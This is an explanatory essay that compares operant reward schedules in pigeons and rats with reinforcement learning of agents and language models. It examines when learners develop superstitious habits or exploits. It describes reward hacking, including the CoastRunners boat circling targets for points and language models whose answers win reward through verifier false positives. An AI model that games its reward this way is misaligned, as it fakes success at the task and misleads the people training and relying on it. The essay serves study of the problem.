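# How reward schedules shape exploit-seeking in reinforcement learning agents

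## Reward schedules, reward functions and exploits

A reward schedule is the rule that determines when a learner gets a reward, based on what the learner does, how much time has passed, or both. The term comes from experimental psychology. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied rats and pigeons that press bars or peck keys for food. They have found that the same animal, with the same food, behaves quite differently depending on when the food comes. Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, uses a similar setup, in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes in ways that tend to raise its score.

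Researchers in both fields know that a rule can produce behaviour nobody wanted. The learner sometimes picks up a useless habit, and sometimes finds a way to collect the reward without doing the job. Machine learning researchers have several names for the second behaviour, including reward hacking, specification gaming and exploit.

### The operant chamber and its schedules

Most of the evidence on schedules comes from the operant chamber, which the American psychologist B. F. Skinner invented. His article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957) describes a version for pigeons. A partition divides a box in two, and behind an opening in the partition is a plastic plate, the "key", which works as an electric switch. When a hungry pigeon pecks the key, the circuit can move a tray of grain within reach for about four seconds. A pen crosses a paper tape and steps up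 a little with each peck, so the slope of the line gives the rate of pecking. Food straight after a peck makes further pecks more frequent. An event that has this effect on the behaviour it follows is called a reinforcer. If the experimenter disconnects the tray, pecking declines, which psychologists call extinction.

The simplest schedule, continuous reinforcement, rewards every response, so each peck brings grain. Skinner came upon the alternatives when he was running out of his homemade food pellets on a Saturday afternoon and asked himself why he had to reward every press of the bar. Carl Cheney tells this story in a foreword to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), which Skinner later wrote with Charles Ferster. The book draws on more than 70,000 hours of recordings and about a quarter of a billion responses.

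Ratio schedules base rewards on the number of responses. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the animal must respond a set number of times for each reward. One pigeon in the American Scientist article got grain after every 210 pecks, and it pecked fast, with short pauses after the food. On a variable-ratio schedule, the required number changes more or less at random around an average. Skinner's example is the gambling machine, which keeps people playing at a very high rate for little return.

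Interval schedules reward the first response made after a certain time has passed, however many responses came before it. On a fixed-interval schedule of ten minutes, a pigeon is rewarded for its first peck once ten minutes have passed since the last reward. Pigeons on this schedule hardly peck at the start of each interval and speed up towards its end. On a variable-interval schedule, the wait varies at random around an average, say three minutes, and the birds peck at a steady rate throughout.

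On a time schedule, food or water arrives by the clock, whatever the animal does. In the experiment in *Machine learning to detect schedules using spatiotemporal data of behavior*, some rats got water every 30 seconds (a fixed-time schedule), and others got it after gaps of 3 to 88 seconds that averaged 30 (a variable-time schedule). Fixed-time schedules are easy to confuse with fixed-interval schedules, which require the animal to respond.

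Psychologists call the degree to which reward depends on behaviour the contingency, and it can be drawn as a curve. *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions* (Silveira, Siqueira and colleagues, 2021) plots rewards per minute against responses per minute. For a variable-ratio schedule with an average requirement of *n* responses, the curve is a straight line through zero with slope 1/*n*. On a ratio of 100, a pigeon that pecks 50 times a minute earns a reward every two minutes on average, and one that pecks 200 times a minute earns two rewards every minute. For a variable-time schedule the line is flat, because pecking has no effect on reward. For a variable-interval schedule the curve rises at first and then levels off, because pecking faster doesn't make the next reward available any sooner.

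### Agents, policies and reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment and learns by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug, which receives positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which takes the current situation as input and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), and the agent learns by adjusting the network's numerical weights.

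In the standard mathematical treatment, an agent in state *s* takes action *a* and ends up in state *s′*. The reward function assigns a numerical reward, R(*s*, *a*, *s′*), to each such transition. The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it particular skills, such as mathematics and programming. In a typical round of reinforcement learning, the model gets a problem and writes several answers, which differ because it picks its words with some randomness. A verifier, which is a program or another model, scores each answer to determine whether it earns reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely.

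A common way to do this is the group-relative update, which compares several answers to the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers to an algebra problem, and the verifier gives 1 to two of them and 0 to the rest. The average is 0.25, so the update makes the two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight get the same score, none is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

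Verifiers make mistakes. A verifier that runs only a few tests on a program may miss a bug and pass it. A wrong answer that the verifier rewards is called a false positive, and the training update reinforces it just as it would a correct answer.

Developers also have to decide what to score. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as the answer to an algebra problem. A step reward is given for progress towards that result, such as each correct line of working. DeepMind (2020) noted that rewarding progress makes some tasks easier to learn but can also change which behaviour receives the most reward.

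### Superstitious behaviour and exploits

In 1948 Skinner reported that pigeons fed at fixed times developed odd habits, such as turning counter-clockwise about the cage. He called these habits superstitious. Psychologists still disagree about what causes them, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) recount in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*. Whatever the cause, the term is useful for behaviour that persists although it has no effect on reward, since the pigeons would have been fed whether or not they turned.

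An exploit does bring reward. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), published well before reinforcement learning became a routine part of training language models. It describes an agent that OpenAI had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The point of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

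The agent learned to stay in an isolated lagoon and turn in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Each target worked rather like an interval schedule. After a hit, it gave no reward until it reappeared and was hit again. Because three targets were close together, the agent got more reward by circling them than by racing. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story, think it unlikely that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon. The schedule an agent faces therefore depends on both the reward function and the environment, and the designers of the boat experiment had not looked closely at either.

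Dharna and colleagues divide exploits into two kinds. In the first, the reward function rewards the wrong behavior and needs to be changed. In the second, the reward function is reasonable, but the agent can skip the task because of a bug or gap in the environment, so the remedy is to repair the environment. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and the boat example is close to it.

A practical way to tell superstition from an exploit is to ask whether the reward would fall if the behaviour stopped. The boat's score would drop, but the turning pigeon would still get its food. A single performance can contain both. Ferster and Skinner assume that food strengthens both the peck and whatever else the bird is doing as it pecks, such as holding a particular posture. The bird has to peck to get the food, but it may not need to hold that posture. Similarly, if a phrase appears in all of a language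 model's rewarded answers, it may be influencing the verifier or it may have no effect. Reading the answers will not show which is true, but removing the phrase and scoring them again might.

An observer needs to know only the reward schedule to call a behaviour superstitious, but must also know what the designer wanted to call it an exploit. This is why formal definitions of a hackable reward compare the reward in use with a second reward that represents the designer's intention.

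### What "sparse" means

Researchers often say that a reward is sparse, and that sparse rewards cause trouble. They use the word for at least three things.

It can mean few rewards per unit of time. A pigeon on a three-minute variable-interval schedule gets at most about twenty grain rewards an hour. In another experiment in the American Scientist article, only pecks that followed a pause of three minutes or more brought food, and the bird collected about 250 rewards in 143 hours, fewer than two an hour.

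Sparse reward can mean that reward comes only at the end of an attempt. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) begin from this usage in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, where a reward is sparse when the agent gets little or no feedback until it has completed the task. For example, a language model might write several pages of working and receive one score for its final answer. Outcome rewards are usually sparse in this way, while step rewards usually are not. A single score at the end makes learning harder because it does not show which of the many steps deserved credit.

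It can also mean that the honest success rate is low, so few attempts earn reward by doing the task as intended. For example, the final goal of the dungeon game NetHack is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that, as Dharna and colleagues explain, rewarding it alone gives an agent nothing to learn from.

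These quantities often go together, but they can vary separately. A model that gets nineteen out of twenty short sums right and receives one score per sum is rewarded only at the end of each attempt, but its rewards are frequent and its honest success rate is high. The boat in the lagoon scored points constantly without finishing the race. An exploit can make reward plentiful while honest success stays as rare as before. Anyone who claims that sparse reward leads to exploits therefore has to specify which of these quantities was low and whether it was measured before or after the exploit appeared.

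Molinghen and Lenaerts also offer a formal definition, and it measures something else again. They treat a task as a network in which the points are states and the links are transitions. Let *E* be the set of all transitions and *E*⁺ the set of those that pay more than the base reward, which is typically zero. Then

reward density = |*E*⁺| / |*E*|

or, in words, the number of rewarded transitions divided by the number of all transitions. A task has sparse rewards if its density is above zero but far below one. The definition sets no threshold; its use is to rank tasks against each other.

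They argue that density is a poor guide to how hard a task is. They built a small maze with 101 transitions, three of which led to the goal and carried a reward, for a density of 3/101, or about 0.0297. Then they disabled up to four unrewarded transitions, which raised the density to as much as 3/97, or about 0.0309. In every version they let an agent wander at random for 200,000 steps, with a limit of 12, 13 or 14 steps per attempt. As density went up, the agent reached the goal less often. Some of the disabled transitions had evidently helped it get there in time, even though they carried no reward. The differences in density are tiny and the researchers picked the maze to make their point, so the result doesn't establish a general trend, but it does refute the idea that a higher density of reward always means an easier task.

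A further experiment shows that the timing of rewards matters as well as their density. Several agents had to get past laser beams, which they could block for one another, before they could reach the exits. In the original task, crossing a beam was necessary but earned nothing, a situation that Molinghen and Lenaerts call zero-incentive dynamics. When they added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, the agents learned a good policy much faster. When they delayed that reward by one to four steps, learning suffered, and longer delays led to worse policies even though reward density stayed the same.

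The definition also counts each transition once, however often the agent makes it, which limits what it can show about exploits. A racecourse with a few rewarded targets among thousands of possible moves has a low density, but a boat can still collect points continually by circling among those targets.

### How far the two vocabularies match

Contingency is the term from animal research that carries over most exactly. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes an experiment on 16 pairs of copies of a language model. In every training update, each copy went through eight episodes and received exactly two rewards. One copy in each pair was rewarded only for one particular answer, while its twin was rewarded in two episodes drawn without regard to the answers. The copies thus received the same number of rewards but differed in contingency, much as a pigeon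 on a ratio schedule differs from one on a time schedule. The parallel is imperfect because the experimenters wrote the answers in advance, whereas a pigeon produces its own pecks.

The table gives the nearest equivalents for the main terms.

| Animal research | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Animal | Agent, such as a language model |
| Operant chamber | Training environment |
| Response, such as a peck | Action; for a language model, often a whole answer |
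| Reinforcer, such as grain | Positive reward; in a group-relative update, a score above the group's average |
| Reward schedule | Reward function and verifier, together with the environment |
| Food on a time schedule | Reward assigned at random, as for the twin copies in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* |
| Partial reinforcement: reward on only some of the occasions on which a behaviour occurs | A verifier that rewards a given behaviour only some of the time |
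| Extinction | Further training after a behaviour has stopped earning reward |
| Rate of responding | Share of attempts that show the behaviour |

The match between animal experiments and language model training is loosest for schedules that depend on time. A pigeon in a chamber can peck at any moment rather than in separate trials, which is why Ferster and Skinner used the rate of responding as their basic measurement. On an interval schedule, the chance that the next peck will be rewarded rises while the bird waits. A language model in training makes separate attempts, and nothing happens to it between them that a schedule could count. Interval schedules therefore have no obvious equivalent in this training, and random reward is only the closest equivalent to food delivered on a timer.

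Another difference is that a model never gets full. Skinner had to end the 143-hour session because the pigeon was earning so much grain that it was rapidly gaining weight, and a full pigeon stops working. Rewards also take effect differently. One helping of grain immediately raises a hungry pigeon's rate of pecking, while a group-relative update happens only after the verifier has scored a whole group of answers, and it depends on how each answer's score compares with the others.

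The behaviour a learner already has before training also matters. Ferster and Skinner note that pecking in pigeons has "a certain genetic unity", a recognisable form that the bird does not have to learn in the chamber. Evolution has given the pigeon a stock of behaviour, some of it connected with food, before it receives its first reward. A language model starts with what it learned in pretraining from a great deal of human text, presumably including many of the shortcuts that people have written down. Pretraining may therefore play a role similar to evolution's by determining which behaviours reward can act on, but experiments are needed to test how far the comparison holds.

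### Four views of unwanted behaviour

Animal research offers four views of how reward schedules produce behaviour the trainer did not want. Skinner's accidental-strengthening view is that a reward strengthens whatever the learner was doing just before it, whether or not that behaviour brought the reward. The evolved-behaviour view is that food delivered on a time schedule elicits behaviour the species already has, such as its ways of searching for food. The scarcity view is that learners vary their behaviour more when reward becomes rare, and this leads some of them to exploits. The payoff view is that learners come to do whatever the schedule rewards, so exploits appear where they earn more reward than the intended behaviour and the learner is able to find them.

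## Two explanations of superstitious behaviour in animals

A hungry pigeon develops a routine when a machine feeds it at set times, whatever the bird does. On the accidental-strengthening view, the food creates this routine by chance, whereas on the evolved-behaviour view it brings out something the pigeon could already do. The two views have different implications for how free reward, meaning reward that comes regardless of behaviour, will affect any kind of learner.

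### Skinner's eight pigeons

Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), kept eight pigeons at 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock swung a hopper of food within reach and left it there for five seconds. The food came on schedule whatever the bird did. Six of the eight still developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing or pecking movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these movements in noticeable strength before the regular feeding began.

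In his explanation, the bird happens to be making some movement when the hopper appears, so it tends to make that movement again. The more often it makes the movement, the more likely the next feeding is to coincide with it and strengthen it further. Suppose a pigeon spends a tenth of its time turning, so that about one feeding in ten arrives during a turn. If those feedings raise turning to three tenths of its time, about three feedings in ten will arrive during a turn. Turns that bring no food weaken the habit, so it forms only if the feedings strengthen it faster than those turns weaken it.

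Skinner used the same balance to explain why short intervals worked best. Fifteen seconds was very effective and one minute much less so. During a long wait the bird makes many unrewarded movements, and its behaviour becomes more varied. Two seconds after the hopper withdraws, a pigeon is almost always close by and facing it, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage. A quick second feeding is therefore more likely to coincide with the same movement as the first. Once a habit was strong, Skinner could lengthen the interval, and one bird kept repeating its movement at a high rate with two minutes between feedings.

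Skinner watched another bird for many hours with food coming once a minute. It began with a sharp movement of the head to the left, then started turning its whole body, and ended up hopping from the right foot to the left. When he switched off the clock, so that no food came, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it had almost stopped. When he switched the clock on again, the hopping came back. He then extinguished the hopping a second time and restarted the food. This time the bird began walking about the cage, and it never hopped from side to side again. This is the best evidence in the paper for his view, because the bird, the cage and the schedule had stayed the same and only the habit had changed, as one would expect if the habit arises by chance.

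However, the evidence is thin. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, criticises Skinner's paper for omitting the number of sessions, the method of identifying responses, and how close in time each movement came to the food. Hopping was the only response Skinner recorded by machine, and he reported a change of habit after extinction in only one bird.

### Three rewarded pecks

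The psychologist Allen Neuringer (1970) later tested the idea with key pecking, which a machine can easily count. He rewarded pigeons for three pecks and then gave them free food at varying times, which was enough to keep them pecking. FORRT's *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck-Produced Reinforcements*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Gleeson and colleagues in 1989, and records it as successful.

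In Neuringer's version, each peck also produced a flash of light, which the birds might have come to find rewarding in itself. Gleeson and colleagues left out the flash, and their pigeons, which had never been in an experiment before, still kept pecking. But the researchers also measured the time between pecks and food and found that the two rarely, if ever, coincided exactly. If accidental strengthening is the explanation, food must be able to strengthen a peck that came a little earlier, and defenders of this view have to specify how long the delay can be.

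In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) found similar evidence in people. They rewarded presses on one button on a variable-interval schedule averaging 30 seconds and never rewarded presses on a second button. Most participants pressed both. A press on the useless button often came just before a rewarded press on the other, and Catania and Cutts concluded that this kept the useless presses going. When they imposed a delay after each switch between buttons, so that a useless press could no longer come right before a reward, the useless presses stopped. Ingvarsson and Fernandez are not convinced, because the delay might have affected behaviour in some other way. Still, few other experiments test the mechanism so directly.

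Free reward alone has produced less superstitious behaviour in people. In an experiment by Ono (1987), 20 students sat in front of three levers and received rewards on fixed-time or variable-time schedules of 30 or 60 seconds. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that only three of the students developed consistent superstitious habits. Even those three cases are hard to interpret, because a person can form a theory about the levers and act on it, and the theory may then sustain the behaviour with little help from the reward.

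### Feeding behaviour that nobody trained

Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially, reported in 1961 that behaviour typical of a species often came to disrupt a response the animal seemed to have learned well. They called this instinctive drift. Steele gives the example of a raccoon that had learned to deposit a coin in exchange for food, but spent time "washing" the coin first, as raccoons do with food. Washing delayed the raccoon's meal, so it doesn't fit the definition of superstitious behaviour, which has no effect on reward. It also doesn't fit Skinner's explanation, since the raccoon was drifting away from the response that food had followed most closely.

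A few years later Brown and Jenkins found that pigeons would peck a key without being trained to. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, they lit the key shortly before delivering grain, which came whether or not the pigeon pecked. Psychologists call this procedure autoshaping. Within 160 trials, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the lit key, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. In control groups where the light did not come before food, pigeons did not reliably peck. Williams and Williams (1969) then changed the rule so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food, but the pigeons kept pecking.

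Autoshaping complicates the evidence from pecking. Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that several experiments supporting accidental strengthening, including Neuringer's, used coloured or flashing lights, which may have drawn the pecks. The replication without a flash answers part of this objection, but pigeons also peck to eat. A pigeon that keeps pecking near a source of food may have formed a habit from three rewards, or it may be doing what pigeons do around food, so a movement unrelated to eating would make a better test.

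### Interim and terminal behaviour

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure but recorded the birds' behaviour in much more detail. An observer pressed buttons to log sixteen kinds of behaviour, from preening to flapping the wings, so that they could calculate how often each occurred in each second after a feeding. Four pigeons received free food on two schedules, one after the other. The fixed-time schedule delivered food every 12 seconds, and the variable-time schedule delivered it at intervals of 3 to 21 seconds, averaging about 8. Sessions ended after 64 feedings, and each bird had 26 to 111 sessions on each schedule.

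Over time each bird settled into a few sequences and rarely did things out of order. Staddon and Simmelhag divided the behaviour into two classes. Interim behaviour came soon after a feeding, when more food was unlikely. It included turning in circles, flapping the wings and walking along the feeder wall, and it varied a good deal from bird to bird. Terminal behaviour began later and usually went on until the food arrived. On the fixed schedule, the terminal behaviour of all four birds was pecking at the wall around the feeder.

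The strongest evidence against Skinner's explanation comes from Bird 49, which had no previous experience of experiments. For its first seven sessions on the fixed schedule, it did little except keep its head in the feeder opening. Food repeatedly arrived while its head was there, so if coincidence with food strengthens behaviour, this behaviour should have persisted. But in the eighth session the bird abruptly began pecking the wall, which it had not done before. Pecking remained its terminal behaviour for the rest of the experiment, 66 sessions in all. Three of the four birds initially kept their heads in the feeder more than they did anything else, and all three later switched to pecking.

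Skinner's account could explain why pecking lasted, since food began to coincide with pecking too once a bird had started to peck. But it would not explain why pecking, which food had never followed before, displaced a behaviour that food had followed hundreds of times.

Staddon and Simmelhag also had some birds peck a lit key for their food, on a fixed-interval schedule of 12 seconds. These birds showed much the same pattern of interim and terminal behaviour as the birds that got food regardless of what they did. The researchers suggested that the requirement to peck may have mainly determined where the birds pecked, and had less influence on how or how often they pecked.

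One candidate explanation is stimulus substitution, which comes from Pavlov's work on reflexes. When a signal regularly comes before food, an animal starts responding to the signal as it would to the food. In these experiments the signal is the passage of time, and pigeons respond to food by pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this described most of their results but could not be the whole explanation. Bird 29's terminal behaviour throughout the variable schedule was to keep its head in the feeder, and it began pecking only in the twelfth session after the switch to fixed times. Other researchers had used autoshaping to get pigeons to peck when the reward was relief from electric shock, and shock is not known to make pigeons peck. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed a broader account, modelled on natural selection, in which an animal's history and situation determine which behaviours it tries,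 and reward then selects among them.

### The nine experiments of Timberlake and Lucas

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) investigated why Skinner had seen a different habit in almost every bird while Staddon and Simmelhag had seen so much pecking. They ran nine experiments, usually with four pigeons each, in a chamber much larger than the standard one. In most experiments, free food came every 15 seconds, 40 times a session, and an observer recorded the bird's behaviour every three seconds.

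In the first experiment, all four birds did nearly the same thing. After eating, they often circled away from the feeder. Then they came back and moved along the feeder wall until the next meal, stepping from side to side, bobbing their heads, bumping the wall with their breasts and scratching at it with their feet. Timberlake and Lucas called this wall-directed behaviour, and it appeared within the first two sessions. None of the birds pecked the wall, so stimulus substitution fit the results no better than accidental strengthening did.

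The next two experiments looked at the effect of the birds' history. In Experiment 2, the researchers trained two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then switched to free food. The trained behaviours should have had an advantage, since the birds were doing them often and food would keep coinciding with them. Instead, both declined rapidly, and wall-directed behaviour replaced them. In Experiment 3, four birds that had already developed wall-directed behaviour went 12 sessions without food, until they hardly moved. When free food returned, so did the wall-directed behaviour. Skinner's hopping bird had done something new when its food returned, but Timberlake and Lucas suggested that this may have been just another behaviour from the same repertoire.

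In Experiments 4 and 5, Timberlake and Lucas made food depend on what the birds did. First they gave food as soon as a bird had stayed within 8 centimetres of the feeder wall for three seconds. Three of the four birds spent a slightly smaller share of their time there, because they still walked away after eating and the wait for the next meal was now shorter. When the rule was adjusted so that food came no more often than before, there was no consistent change. Then, with four new birds, they withheld food from any bird that was near the wall. All four still developed wall-directed behaviour. One kept it up despite the lost meals, another soon took to standing motionless to one side, and the other two gradually replaced it with circling and with bobbing towards the middle of the chamber. The researchers had already seen all of these alternatives in birds that were given food regardless of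 what they did.

The researchers ran three more experiments to try to produce the pecking that Staddon and Simmelhag had reported. In Experiment 6, cutting the time at the feeder to two seconds made no difference, either in the four birds from Experiment 1 or in four new ones. In Experiment 7, they used four pigeons of another breed, the White King, and one pecked persistently. Shortening the interval to nine seconds increased pecking in that bird and wall-directed behaviour in the others. In Experiment 8, they continued for 50 sessions, and two of four birds came to peck in about a fifth of the observations. Breed and length of training probably explain part of the disagreement between the two laboratories.

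For Experiment 9, they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor. They reasoned that if free food brings out the pigeon's ways of searching for food, a feeder in the floor should bring out the way pigeons search the ground. Two of the four birds walked around the centre of the chamber with their heads bobbing towards the floor, much as pigeons do when looking for scattered grain. Another circled and then spent most of its time stepping and bobbing at a side wall, and the fourth mixed the two patterns.

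Timberlake and Lucas admit that they cannot say what wall-directed behaviour is for. They note that young pigeons step, bump and bob their heads in a similar way when begging for food. But almost any movement a pigeon makes might resemble something pigeons do in the wild, and this is a weakness of the evolved-behaviour view, because an explanation that fits every possible result explains little. The floor feeder is better evidence because the researchers predicted its effect in advance. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a comparison between species that is also better evidence. When given free food, ring-necked doves, which are close relatives of pigeons, behaved much like pigeons. Chickens on the same schedules almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when they forage. If chance coincidences between movement and food caused these behaviours, they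 should not differ by species in this way.

### Fixed and variable times

On the accidental-strengthening view, regular timing should help a habit form. A pigeon tends to do similar things in a similar order after each meal, so a clock that delivers food every 15 seconds will keep rewarding whatever the bird usually does at the fifteenth second. Skinner acknowledged that this gave his procedure some connection with the bird's behaviour. Food at irregular times would coincide with a wider range of movements, so habits should be weaker.

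Staddon and Simmelhag did not find the behaviours weaker on the variable schedule, where pecking was also the terminal behaviour of three of their four birds. The main difference was timing. With food every 12 seconds, the birds began their terminal behaviour six to eight seconds after the previous feeding. On the variable schedule, where food could come after as little as three seconds, they began after about two, and most showed fewer kinds of interim behaviour. Two birds eased off slightly between the twelfth and seventeenth seconds. The schedule included no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird still unfed after 13 seconds would get no food until at least the 21st. The birds had apparently learned when food was likely, and their behaviour followed that likelihood.

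Free food has a different effect on a response that the animal previously had to make to get food. Zeiler (1968) compared fixed and variable schedules of free food in pigeons that had already learned to peck a key. In this and other experiments, birds pecked less once food no longer depended on pecking. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, the rate often fell close to zero. In some of these experiments, the interval between free feedings was the same as in training (5 to 240 seconds), so a change in how often food came can't explain the drop. The timing of free food thus seems to influence when a bird acts, while breaking the link between pecks and food reduces how much it pecks on both fixed and variable schedules.

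### Where earlier training makes a difference

The decline in pecking can support either view, depending on which part of it one emphasises. Supporters of accidental strengthening point to the pecking that usually survives for a while. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, avoided the special status of pecking by choosing a movement that pigeons would not normally make, raising the head into an invisible sphere three centimetres wide near the back of the chamber. Cameras tracked each bird's head and a computer detected when it entered the sphere.

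Eldridge and colleagues first gave three pigeons free food every 15 seconds, and all three developed back-and-forth movements at the feeder wall, much as in the experiments of Timberlake and Lucas. Next the birds had to touch a sphere to get food, on a fixed-interval schedule of 15 seconds, and they stopped moving along the wall. When free food returned, so did the wall movements. But after eating, the birds also tended to head towards the sphere, which none of them had done in the first phase, before returning to the wall in time for the next meal. Two birds did this consistently and the third less so. When all food stopped, both habits appeared together at first, then separately, and finally disappeared.

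Eldridge and colleagues argue that accidental strengthening can explain all of this. A pigeon close to the feeder when the food arrives gets to it sooner and eats more before the hopper drops. Being near the wall at the end of the interval is therefore rewarded, even though no experimenter planned it, and this would push all birds towards the same terminal behaviour. Early in the interval a bird loses no food by wandering off, so an accidental habit can survive then as the first step of a sequence that ends in food.

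This is a good argument, and it weakens the claim that similar behaviour in different birds rules out a role for reward. It also makes Timberlake and Lucas's fourth experiment weaker evidence, because an extra reward for being near the feeder might not change much if being there was already an advantage. It does not explain the fifth experiment well, in which birds lost their food by staying near the wall and one stayed anyway. It also does not explain why pigeons near the feeder bob their heads and bump the wall with their breasts. However, the arbitrary training did have a lasting effect, and evolved behaviour alone does not explain why a pigeon would walk towards an invisible sphere. The birds that Timberlake and Lucas had trained to turn also moved about more afterwards than birds trained to peck.

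Accidental strengthening thus looks more likely when the animal has already earned rewards with a response, but even then it does not happen reliably. Rey and colleagues, whose work Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, found that three of nine college students briefly responded more on a variable-time schedule, but the effect did not recur when they repeated the condition. Therapists also use free rewards, such as attention every few minutes, to reduce self-injury and other problem behaviour. If accidental strengthening were common, this treatment would often make the behaviour worse, since the attention would sometimes arrive just after the person had hurt themselves. Researchers have rarely reported this, and where they have, withholding the reward for a few seconds after the problem behaviour quickly reversed it.

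A related question is whether animals can tell that a reward was an accident. Killeen (1978) taught pigeons to peck one key if they had just caused a light to go off and another if it had gone off by itself, and they were right in 80 to 90 percent of trials. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, repeated this with six pigeons and three kinds of event. The birds were best at judging whether they had caused a light to go off, worse with a three-second blackout and worst with food. They were not generally biased towards judging that they had caused the event. Pigeons can therefore often recognise an accident, which counts against the idea that superstition is simply a failure to notice what causes what. However, the superstition experiments used food, which the pigeons judged least accurately.

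### Which results each view can explain

| Result | Accidental strengthening | Evolved behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Skinner's birds developed different habits | Expected | Possible, if the habits were parts of one repertoire |
| Later researchers saw similar behaviour in nearly all birds | Possible only if being near the feeder paid | Expected |
| Pecking displaced the head-in-feeder response | Not explained | Fits, though not why the switch was so sudden |
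| Animals kept up behaviour that delayed or cancelled food | Not explained | Expected |
| Doves and chickens behaved differently on the same schedules | Not explained | Expected |
| Pigeons went on pecking after three rewarded pecks | Expected, if food can act across a gap | Possible, because pecking is feeding behaviour |
| Pigeons kept heading for the invisible sphere | Expected | Not explained |
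| People pressed a useless button until a delay separated it from reward | Expected | Not explained |

The results in the lower rows involve a response that the learner had been rewarded for, or one that came just before a rewarded response. Those in the upper rows mostly involve animals whose routine came from free food alone, or behaviour that persisted against the trainer's wishes. In the upper-row cases, the evolved-behaviour view is much better supported, and Skinner's explanation of his own experiment is probably wrong. Chance coincidence can apparently prolong or rearrange behaviour that reward has already established. The evidence that it can create a new habit consists only of Skinner's informal observations and the behaviour of a few of the students Ono tested.

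### New habits or amplified old ones

Any tendencies an artificial learner has from earlier training are its counterpart to a species' evolved behaviour. If accidental strengthening is the main process, reward unconnected with behaviour should give the learner new and arbitrary habits. These would depend on which actions happened to come before the first few rewards, so identical copies of a learner should develop different habits if their early rewards follow different actions. If the evolved-behaviour view carries over, the same reward should amplify what the learner already tended to do. Identical copies should then end up behaving alike, and learners with different earlier training should behave differently, as the doves and chickens did.

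Amplification of an already common action would fit both explanations. An action that fills half of a learner's time will coincide with about half of its free rewards, so accidental strengthening also favours common actions. The predictions differ more clearly when a rare action becomes dominant. Under accidental strengthening, this should happen occasionally, with a different action each time, whereas under the evolved-behaviour view the same action should become dominant in copy after copy, as pecking did in one pigeon after another. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter needs a record of what the learner did before the rewards began and the results of several separate runs. Both can be collected with language models rewarded at random.

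## The view that scarce reward makes learners vary what they do

Accidental strengthening and evolved behaviour concern actions that an animal already performs. Neither explains why it would try something unusual, and exploits can be very unusual. In CoastRunners, for example, the boat had to stop racing before it could circle in the lagoon.

The scarcity view's explanation consists of two independent claims. The first is that behaviour becomes more varied as reward becomes less likely, so a learner that is rarely rewarded tries more unusual actions, some of which may be exploits. The second is that learners learn more from each reward when rewards are rare, so they adopt an unusual action sooner if it happens to be rewarded.

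### Lever presses and expected food

Psychologists have long known that behaviour varies more during extinction, but the reason is hard to determine. Devenport (1984) trained rats to enter the odd-numbered arms of a maze. When the food stopped, they entered the even-numbered arms more often, perhaps only because they were no longer rewarded for choosing the odd ones. The rats were also getting less food overall, which might have affected them in other ways.

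Gharib, Derby and Roberts (2001), in *Timing and the control of variation*, avoided both problems by measuring how long a rat held the bar down, which made no difference to the reward. *There Is Room for Conditioning in the Creative Process* (Stahlman, Leising and colleagues, 2013) describes the design. On 80 percent of trials, the first press more than 40 seconds after a signal came on produced food. The other trials lasted 195 seconds and ended without food. On these, press durations became much more variable once the 40 seconds had passed and the usual food had not come. The comparison was between two parts of the same trial, so the rat's recent meals were much the same in both.

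A second experiment separated two possible causes, the omission of expected food and the lower expectation of food afterwards. Expectation strongly affected press duration, while omission had little effect. Gharib and colleagues proposed the rule that the less reward an animal expects, the more the form of its behaviour varies.

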